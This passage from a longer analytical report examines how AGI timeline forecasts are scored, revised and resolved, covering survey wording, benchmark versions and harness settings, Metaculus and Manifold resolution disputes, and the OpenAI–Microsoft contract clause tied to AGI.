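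### Why thirty forecasts are not enough

Suppose a forecaster has given a 10% chance to each of 30 milestones, and all the deadlines have passed. If she is perfectly calibrated, she should expect three to have happened. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the observed rate, is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 30) ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5 percentage points. Luck will usually keep the rate within two standard errors, so anything from zero to six milestones would be consistent with good calibration. Six is also what someone should expect if the true chance was 20%. Thirty forecasts therefore cannot reliably tell a good forecaster from one whose probabilities are half what they should be.

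That calculation assumes that the milestones are independent, like separate coin tosses, but long-range forecasts tend to go wrong together. Rethink Priorities gives the example of the pandemic, which probably upset forecasts made in 2015 on a wide range of topics. In AI, one better training method could bring a dozen milestones forward at once. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.2, the 30 forecasts are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

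Effective sample = 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 4.4

Standard error = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 4.4) ≈ 0.14

The error is now about 14 points, which is larger than the forecast itself. The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, but at that level the effective sample could never exceed five, even with a thousand milestones, so writing more questions would not solve the problem. Forecasters would need results from several separate periods, which would take decades with ten-year forecasts.

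In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. None was statistically significant, though with so few questions the comparison could easily have missed a modest link. For now, trusting the long-range views of people who do well on short-range questions doesn't favor either side, because neither the people most worried about AI nor the least worried can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

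The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

A Yes from Bostrom would be more informative than a No. If he says Yes, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he says No, the superforecasters will have given the outcome 99% and the experts 91%, a ratio of only about 1.09, so a No in 2030 would be almost no help in deciding which group to believe. It would take roughly 26 independent questions like this, all resolving No, to cancel out a single Yes. Other questions for that year, such as the share of people in work or looking for it in rich countries, should be more informative because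 their answers can fall anywhere on a scale.

### What revisions reveal

Researchers don't have to wait until 2030 to see how forecasters change their minds. A forecaster who already expects to raise her probability next year should raise it now. A well-made probability for a fixed year can still change a lot, but the possible rises and falls should balance out on average.

The engineer who forecast the Linden Exam milestone shows how this works. She gave it a 20% chance by the end of 2027 and 40% by the end of 2028. Suppose 2027 ends without the milestone and she has learned nothing else. Her probability for the end of 2028 should fall to (40 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 25%. Had the milestone arrived, it would have risen to 100%. Before either happened, her average expected forecast was

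0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40%

which is where she started. A fall was much likelier than a rise, but the rise would have been four times as large.

Her median date, however, has moved from 2029 to 2030, although nothing has surprised her. With 2027 gone, her median is now the point where the original running total reaches 60% (the 20% already past plus half of the remaining 80%), which happens in 2030. If 2028 also passes without the milestone or any other news, her median will move to the end of 2031. Honest updating therefore explains some of the receding AGI dates for which forecasters are often mocked.

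However, the passage of time cannot explain a median that moves earlier. In the 2022 survey by Grace's team, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2060. A year later it was 2047. Either the respondents had learned something or different people had answered. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys, so the respondents certainly had new information. A large revision after such news is not a sign of bad forecasting. But a legislature that relied on the 2060 date in 2022 would have seen it move by 13 years before most bills could become law.

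The other answers were no steadier. In the same surveys, the median date for AI automating all human labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues also report that asking about the same milestone in a different way can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the HLMI date moved over the whole year.

Sarma and colleagues, assessing the evidence on AI timelines, rate the robustness of specific date predictions as "low" because these predictions have no track record and depend heavily on their assumptions. They rate the robustness of the general shift towards earlier dates as "high" because surveys, prediction markets and models all show it. These ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they will prove.

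The low rating is easy to accept, but the high one is more doubtful. Survey respondents, traders and modellers all saw the same products launch, and many read each other's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. The shift also doesn't show that forecast dates will keep getting earlier. A sensible reader who was sure that next year's survey would give an earlier date would adopt that date now. A drafter should extrapolate the shift only if she thinks forecasters are slow to adjust to news, as they seem to have been about mathematics.

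The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025, when Kokotajlo's median went from about 2027 to about 2030, and slightly earlier in 2026. Only a little of the 2025 change can be explained by the milestone not arriving that year. If he had given it a 10% chance of arriving during 2025, ruling out that year would have moved his median only to the date by which he had previously put the chance at 55%. The rest of the change must have come from evidence of slower progress and from changes to the group's model.

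Revisions in both directions are a better sign than a long run of revisions in one direction, although two revisions are too few to prove much. The group's later forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

### Grading *AI 2027* before its deadline

Readers can also check a detailed scenario early by comparing its first steps with events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At 50%, progress would take twice as long as in the scenario.

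The average covers very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The group also judged most of its predictions without numbers to be on pace, but this is harder for others to check.

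Dividing the scenario's wait for a milestone by the estimated pace gives a revised wait. The scenario came out in April 2025 and has a superhuman coder, an AI system that outdoes the best human programmers, arriving 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the wait becomes 23 / 0.65, or about 35 months, which moves the date to March 2028. By August 2026, the group had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. The table applies the same arithmetic to both estimates.

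| Event | Date in *AI 2027* | At 65% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2028 | January 2028 | June 2027 |
| Superintelligence | End of 2027 | May 2029 | February 2029 | April 2028 |

The new estimate moves the coder's predicted arrival two to nine months earlier. Part of the change may come from the choice of predictions, since the group dropped some that were out of date, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. On SWE-Bench Verified, AI had made only about a fifth of the predicted gain, so dropping that prediction would raise the average.

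The method of averaging matters just as much. The 65% figure comes from averaging the predictions within each category, then averaging the categories. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, which would put the coder in November 2027 instead of March 2028, and a median of 84%, which would put it in July 2027. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure because seven of its 15 predictions were about computing power, and it did not want them to dominate the result. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the date four to eight months later.

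A mistake in a graph made an even larger difference. *AI 2027* included a curve showing how the time horizon for coding tasks would grow, measured at 80% success instead of the usual 50%, but the curve did not match the output of the forecast's own model. Real progress ran at 66% of the pace shown by the published curve, but at 104% of the pace in a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. Taken alone, the first figure would put the superhuman coder in March 2028 and the second in February 2027. Both figures used the same data on AI progress, so the 13-month gap came entirely from the mistake in the graph.

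Simple division also assumes that the pace stays constant. The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow. At a 65% pace, division puts the transition from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for the slowdown moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The *AI 2027* forecasters graded their own work, though they published their figures and disclosed the graphing error. More fundamentally, they could grade only the steps that have had time to happen. The early part of the scenario is mostly about better coding agents, larger computing budgets and higher revenue. Its most important claim is that automated coding leads to superintelligence within about a year, which events in 2025 don't test. Even if AI matched the early steps exactly, the step from automated coding to superintelligence could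 still take ten years or never happen.

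## How wording and resolution criteria change the answer

Forecasters who agree about how fast AI is improving can still give dates decades apart if they answer differently worded questions. A question's meaning can also change after forecasters have answered it, for example if someone revises a test or deletes a category that the question relies on.

### Every task and every occupation

In the 2023 survey by Grace's team, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. The HLMI question covered every task, and the full-automation question covered every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI.

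Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The survey's wording does not support this, because Grace's team told respondents in both cases to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether employers would adopt them. Some respondents may have ignored that instruction. Others may have thought of particular jobs when they read "occupation". Someone who pictures a robot surgeon may well give a later date than someone who pictures tasks in general.

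A modest difference in belief can also produce a large difference between medians. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and thinks each later year adds only 0.2 percentage points. If the word "occupation" makes her lower her probability for every year by 14 points, she gives full automation a 36% chance by 2047 and doesn't reach 50% until 2117. Comparing probabilities for the same year would show the effect of the wording more clearly than comparing medians.

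A flat curve could also explain why the gap shrank from the 104 years in the 2022 survey, because the same rise in probability moves the median further where the curve is flatter.

Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a date or a probability. Suppose a researcher says in 2026 that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Asked instead for its chance of arriving within 20 years and within 50 years, he says 40% and 80%. A straight line between those two answers passes 50% in 2053, 13 years after his first date. The example is invented, but the difference is typical of those that Sarma and colleagues report. In the surveys by Grace's team, people who gave probabilities for fixed years also tended to imply later dates. An office whose forecasts triggered a law could therefore bring the law forward or delay it just by changing the format of its questionnaire.

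### Competing definitions of AGI

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The following month, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first "general AI system" was November 2030.

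According to the AGI Society, a research association, no test of AGI is generally accepted. The proposals it lists include making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, enrolling as a student and holding ordinary jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who criticizes AI companies' claims, answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up. They would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

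Most definitions compare AI with people, but they differ in which people and which abilities they use. Sarma and colleagues ask whether AI can do most economically valuable work, which is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI by the ability to learn. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many others proposed a definition that includes a score. The Center for AI Safety describes it in *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, but Hendrycks directs the Center, so its account is not independent.

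| Definition | What the AI must do | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sarma and colleagues | Most economically valuable work, across many fields | Workers |
| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply | Workers |
| ARC Prize | Learn any skill that a person can, as efficiently | Learners |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a person's range and skill in ten areas of thinking | A well-educated adult |
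| AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts |

A system that did office work very well but could not control a robot might meet the first definition but would not meet the second. If it also needed far more practice than a person to learn a new game, it would not meet ARC Prize's definition either. OpenAI and Microsoft have written another definition into a contract.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted psychologists' tests of human intelligence to score AI systems in ten areas. Each area counts for a tenth of the total, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 58%, a rise of 31 points in 29 months. At that rate the score would reach 100% in late 2028. This extrapolation is weak because the systems scored close to zero on storing long-term memories, and progress in the other nine areas alone cannot bring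 the total to 100%. If a drafter set the threshold at 90%, a system could meet it with perfect scores in those nine areas while remembering nothing from one day to the next.

Forecasters disagree about dates partly because they use different definitions. A drafter can remove that part of the disagreement by choosing one definition, but some would remain. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

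### A test that no longer exists

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asked Metaculus users for a date, and about 1,800 people have since given one. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the original wording, which sets four criteria that a typical college graduate could easily meet. Less than seven years later, all four criteria are causing problems.

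The first is a Turing test, in which judges exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The AI must be able to pass the kind of test that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test* describes the 2018 final. Four judges each spent four 25-minute rounds questioning one program and one person, and a program needed to fool half the judges to win silver. The contest ran once more, in 2019, without judges, and then ended.

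An equivalent test would still count, but people disagree about what is equivalent. In a 2025 experiment, participants judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. A trader on *AGI When*, a market on the play-money prediction site Manifold, pointed out that those conversations lasted only five minutes. Metaculus' administrators have said they expect reasonably well-informed judges who are trying to expose the machine.

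A more literal Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), was less successful. It attracted five forecasters, whose median was July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous about a month after it opened, presumably because the prize no longer existed.

The second criterion is a score of at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. The challenge tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Researchers once hoped that only a machine with common sense could do this. Language models have become good at it, and few people now think a high score is evidence of general intelligence.

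The third criterion is a score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, by a system that saw fewer than ten SAT exams in training. AI systems that prove major theorems can certainly do the mathematics. But developers train their models on much of the public internet and rarely publish exactly what they used, so a capable system could fail because it had seen too many exams, or pass without anyone being able to show it.

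The last criterion is to learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play. In February 2026 the management professor Ethan Mollick counted this as the only criterion left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). It may be within reach of current systems, since OpenAI reports that one of its models has finished a Pokémon game, but developers have little commercial reason to test this.

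Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT. The question requires a single system that passes every test and can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem, so three models that pass one test each do not qualify. It would be a similar mistake to credit GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that the solution came from a stronger internal model.

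The question can resolve through a demonstration, or through a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system would pass. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. These rules may be fine for a forecasting site, but in a law they would let a company settle the matter by announcing that its system would pass.

The median forecast on the Metaculus question was February 2027 when the question had 1,645 forecasters. In late October 2026 it was 3 September 2027, only six weeks earlier than a year before. AI improved enormously over that year, so the forecasters were probably waiting more for someone to run the right tests than for a capable enough system.

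The lower end of the October forecast supports this. Forecasters gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some may not have updated their forecasts. Others may have thought that a system already announced would eventually count, because the question resolves to the day developers first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges recognise it much later.

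Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* has stricter criteria. The AI must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, do well on questions from many subjects and on programming problems, and control a robot that can assemble a model car. The median forecast was June 2033 in October 2025, November 2030 a year later, and April 2030 in November 2026. These tests are still hard enough for progress in AI to change the forecast. However, the rules quoted on Manifold allow the question to resolve on a developer's statement, without a demonstration.

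### Revised tests

An organisation can also change the contents of an existing test. METR replaced version 1.0 of its task suite with version 1.1 in early 2026, adding long tasks and recalculating the task time horizons of older models. An unchanged model could therefore have two official horizons. METR added harder tasks again in November.

A rule that takes effect at "a METR time horizon of 24 hours" needs to specify a version of METR's task suite. Naming the old version would keep the rule's meaning fixed, but that version had too few difficult tasks to measure the best systems. Naming whichever version is current would let METR, a private organisation, move the threshold whenever it improved the suite.

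Epoch AI likewise revised Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, before GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of it. Tier 4 began with 50 problems, each worth two percentage points, so correcting or removing a few can change whether a model reaches a threshold. A 2025 prediction that AI would reach 95% by the end of 2026 was correct for the revised version but may not have been for the original. Rounding could matter too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%, while the AGI Society lists it as 97.6%, so people would have disagreed about whether a clause with a 98% threshold had been met.

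A resolver may also have results for only part of a test. In the AI Digest survey, the result for RE-Bench covers only five of its seven machine learning problems, as Epoch AI explains. The median forecast looked nearly perfect against that partial result. The maximum scores on the seven problems range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82. Leaving out the two problems with the highest maximum scores would lower that average to 1.54, and leaving out the two with the lowest would raise it to 2.03. The forecast may still have been good, but forecasters had not predicted an average over five problems.

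### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games with no instructions, so the player must work out both the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the games in September 2026 using two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did before each move.

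| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's launch page for Astra leads with a score of 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the score to the harness, or setup, and reports revisions to five metrics after the launch. That title overstates the harness's role, because the harness only lets the model keep its own reasoning. But keeping it does raise scores. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

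The gap remained in the next version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with an adapter. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that the model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

Both setups are defensible. The adapter is arguably the fairer test of what customers can do with the product, since a person playing a game remembers why she made her last move. The standard setup treats every company's models alike, which suits a leaderboard. A safety rule should probably use the adapter, because a dangerous user would choose the settings that work best. But if the drafters had written only "90% on ARC-AGI-3", the developer could truthfully claim a score of 70.3% and the regulator 100%.

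ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score on its ARC-AGI benchmark would not prove that a model is AGI. Marcus (2026) agrees in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and expects the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

### A category that OpenAI deleted

The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' persuasive abilities from medium to high during 2025. The median forecast was a 40% chance. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework it uses to track such risks, so the question had no answer.

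This affects how good the forecasters look. Their Brier score for the other three categories was about 0.26. The organisers could have reasoned that OpenAI never raised the rating and counted the question as a No:

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7² + 0.4²) / 4 ≈ 0.23

That would have made the forecasters slightly better than a coin toss instead of slightly worse. Leaving the question out was right, because nobody knows how OpenAI would have rated its later models. But the question was about OpenAI's products, and OpenAI also controlled whether it could be answered. If a law had required safeguards once a developer rated its own model "high" for persuasion, OpenAI could have kept the requirement from applying by editing a document.

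Metaculus annulled another interesting question, *When will an AI program be better than humans*, which was about making forecasts on the site itself. At the time, it had 185 forecasters and a median of August 2032. Bots now forecast almost as well as the site's professional forecasters, so the question might have resolved years before that date.

### Forecasters who change the target

Until 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its forecast dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters were assuming no slowdown. All the group's forecasts now assume development at full speed.

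The difference can be large. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2029 at full speed and a 20% chance if there is a slowdown, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. Her overall probability is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48

so the milestone is more likely than not by 2029 on the group's new basis and less likely than not on the other. The full-speed figure is more useful to a legislature deciding whether to slow AI down, because it does not already include the legislature's own decision. Someone choosing the date for a retraining scheme needs the overall figure. If a slowdown does happen, the full-speed forecast will never get a proper test.

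The AI Futures Project has changed its main coding milestone from a "superhuman coder" to the somewhat less demanding "automated coder". Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that several newspapers exaggerated how far the group's forecasts had moved by comparing its old most likely year with its new median. The most likely year can come well before the median when a distribution has a long tail of later dates.

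### Markets without an owner

A Manifold user called RemNi created about 25 markets on whether AGI would arrive by various years up to 2048, then deleted the account. The creator of a Manifold market normally decides how it resolves. The description of the Manifold market *Will we get AGI before 2026?* requires a system that can understand, plan, learn quickly and learn from experience, much like a human being, but includes no test.

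One of the site's moderators proposed a substitute, which was to tie the markets to another AGI market that relied on a demanding Turing test. Traders objected that they had bet No because RemNi did not seem to want such a test. Many preferred a "drop-in remote worker", meaning an AI that an employer could use like a new member of staff. Another trader replied that such a system might do useful work without learning quickly, which RemNi's description required. The moderator thought everyone agreed that an AGI would at least have to pass a long, well-designed Turing test, but one trader disagreed because many humans might fail it if the judges suspected them of being machines.

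Cancelling the markets would have taken back profits that traders had already made. The moderator also disclosed that he had bet heavily on No, and said he leaned towards the easier Turing test to avoid accusations of bias. He seems to have been scrupulous, but a conflict of interest can still affect the outcome if a moderator overcorrects for it.

The argument mattered little for the 2026 market, which was priced at 1.1%, but it will have to be settled for the markets on later years. If the head of a public office left, a successor would at least take over. The successor would work from the same legal wording but might not share its drafters' idea of what AGI meant.

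### Whether stricter criteria would help

Careful drafting could have prevented several of these problems. Question writers can specify the test version, the setup, the reasoning effort, and who takes over if the resolver leaves. Matthew Barnett wrote an especially careful Turing test for Metaculus. It lasts at least two hours, and the judges and human participants are all experts on the ways AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. The median forecast for an AI passing was May 2029.

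A Turing test is clear enough for a resolver to apply, but it measures how well a machine imitates a person, and a very capable machine might fail. Companies train their models not to pass themselves off as people, so one Manifold trader expected such a test to be passed a year or two after AGI arrived. The machine must also hide what it knows. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot was the best in the 2018 Loebner contest, said that knowing the exact population of Norway would make a contestant seem less human. Somebody also has to organise the test. The question might stay open for years after an AI could replace most office workers, because no company had built a version that hid its abilities.

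Systems that strict criteria were meant to exclude can also meet them. A developer could train a model on pronouns, SAT problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it might meet most of the conditions for weakly general AI while being poor at everything else. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the price implies a 76% chance that the system that meets even the stricter Metaculus criteria will not deserve to be called AGI. That number is weak evidence, because only seven people have traded and the market's creator will decide by whether he feels comfortable using the term. His resolution rule is more informative than the price, because he could find no better way to check a strict definition than his own sense of whether the result seemed right.

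The mismatch tends to grow as forecasts look further ahead. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. A precise test can work well for a question that resolves next year, but a statute that names the same test may take two years to pass, and by then every new system might meet the threshold, including harmless ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep writing new tests and hold some back from developers. That would keep the measurements useful, but the law could not specify the test in advance.

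In the Linden case, the drafters could specify the 2027 edition of the exam and let developers use any memory tools they sell to customers. They could also have the Commissioner choose an equivalent exam if the Institute closed or the old questions leaked. Developers' lawyers would then argue about whether the new exam was equivalent, and the state would have to rely on the Commissioner's judgement, which the drafters had hoped to avoid by naming an exam.

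## Contracts and company promises tied to AI milestones

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether AGI had arrived. Both companies could afford excellent lawyers and had billions of dollars at stake in the wording. They still had to replace the test for AGI, then change who would decide whether it had been met, and in April 2026 they stopped using the milestone. Some of the contract's terms come from the companies, and others only from press reports.

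| Date | Test for AGI | Who decided | Where the terms come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | The contract for the test, press reports for the board's role |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI's board | Press reports |
| October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | OpenAI's announcement |
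| April 2026 | None | Nobody | OpenAI's announcement |

### A licence that stopped at AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The next year, OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft and a plan to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. The announcement described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. This is a much harder test than the charter's, since most paid work does not require a world expert. The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI became public as a trial exhibit in 2026. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition, which is almost identical to the charter's.

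The AGI exclusion let OpenAI raise money without selling control of the technology it most worried about. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license anything it built. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) reports that OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI. After such a declaration, Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones.

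OpenAI, which decided whether the milestone had been reached, therefore stood to gain from declaring it early, while Microsoft stood to gain from a later declaration. Microsoft's protection was mostly practical. OpenAI depended on its money and data centres, and a doubtful declaration would have ended in court, where lawyers could have argued for years about whether "most" work meant most jobs, most hours or most wages.

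Microsoft probably accepted this clause because AGI seemed far away. Suppose losing access to the later models would cost it $50 billion. If AGI has a 2% chance of arriving while the contract lasts, the clause costs Microsoft $1 billion on average. At 40%, it costs $20 billion, and Microsoft would have a strong reason to renegotiate.

### A test in dollars

The first known change came in 2023. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, which had seen documents OpenAI gave investors. According to the report, AGI would count as achieved under the 2023 agreement only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Neither company has published this test.

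Profits are easier to measure than economically valuable work, so the new test made a surprise declaration harder. It also favoured Microsoft, whose rights would now last until OpenAI could pay its early investors all they were owed. But the test no longer measured an AI system's abilities. A system that lost money would fail even if it could replace most scientists, and a chatbot might pass by selling enough advertising.

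The word "ability" can also be read in two very different ways. If OpenAI had to earn the $100 billion, it would have needed 25 years at its late-2025 revenue of about $20 billion a year, assuming a fifth of that was profit. If it only had to show that its systems could earn that much, the board could have relied on a sales projection. The clause would then have worked like a forecast trigger, with the interested party making the forecast. Forecasts of AI revenue are not reliable enough for that. Respondents to AI Digest's survey were wrong by almost half when forecasting only a year ahead.

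### The expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI could have lost as much as $10 billion in funding if it had not converted by the end of the year. Microsoft used this leverage to rewrite the clause.

OpenAI (2025) announced the new terms on 28 October. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would also receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI.

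The panel took the final decision away from the party that gained from it. The 2030 date limited how long OpenAI would have to share its research if the companies never agreed. The revenue share had no such date, so OpenAI might have had to pay it indefinitely. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, the share was 20%. On revenue of $20 billion, a panel member's vote might have decided whether OpenAI kept paying $4 billion a year.

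Microsoft now owned about 27% of OpenAI, so the two companies' interests partly overlapped. If the payments had stopped, Microsoft would have lost $4 billion a year in payments, but its share of the money OpenAI kept would have been worth about $1.1 billion. Its net loss would have been around $2.9 billion for each year earlier that the panel found AGI had been reached.

It was sensible to require OpenAI to declare that it had reached the milestone before the panel ruled. The side that wanted the finding had to make the case, and the panel could reject it, which guarded against a premature finding. But nothing in the announced terms let anyone else ask the panel to rule. If OpenAI had chosen not to disclose a system that met the definition, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

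The Decoder is too harsh on the panel when it objects that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision, but the announcement did not define AGI or say who would choose the experts. OpenAI's leaders were not eager to define AGI either. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point.

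The October agreement also gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay below set thresholds of computing power. OpenAI described these thresholds as far above what developers were then using to train leading models. Engineers can check a compute threshold during training, before there is the finished system that a panel would need to judge whether AGI had been reached.

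### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for judging whether AGI had been reached, were unchanged. Amazon had announced a large investment in OpenAI the same day, and OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to reassure people that their own terms still applied. They did not publish the definition, which outsiders had never seen.

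Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage would stay the same, but total payments would be capped. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, though no longer exclusively, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies, and they are almost certainly right.

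The revised deal limited OpenAI's payments to Microsoft with a date and a cap instead of a definition of AGI. A finding that AGI had been reached could no longer end the payments. Neither company could gain from an early or late finding, so they no longer needed anyone to decide whether AGI had been reached. But AGI may not have been the main reason for the change. Directions on Microsoft notes that Microsoft had complained about Amazon's deal without going to court, and OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud.

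The panel had existed for six months, at least on paper, and neither company has announced any ruling by it. In September, Brockman said that AGI had arrived. Under the October terms, the same claim from OpenAI as a company could have opened a case worth billions of dollars a year, but by September such a claim no longer had that effect.

### The question in court

In February 2024, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later fell out with its leaders, asked a California state court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. GPT-4 falls far short of the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. Musk dropped the suit in June and filed another in federal court in August. The new complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted, again relied on OpenAI's public statement that its commercial terms with Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology.

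Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026. By then it was mainly about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure undone. On 18 May an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge dismissed his claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors never considered Microsoft's role.

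No court ruled on whether any model was AGI. A judge can dispose of a case on a time limit, as happened here, without deciding whether a milestone was reached, though people who write event triggers often assume that a judge will settle any dispute. Even a full ruling might have been of little use, because the verdict came more than two years after Musk's first suit, when GPT-4 was long out of date.

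### Amazon's $35 billion

For Amazon's investment, reaching the milestone would trigger a payment instead of ending a right. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information about terms the companies were still negotiating. Under those terms, Amazon would pay $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or went public.

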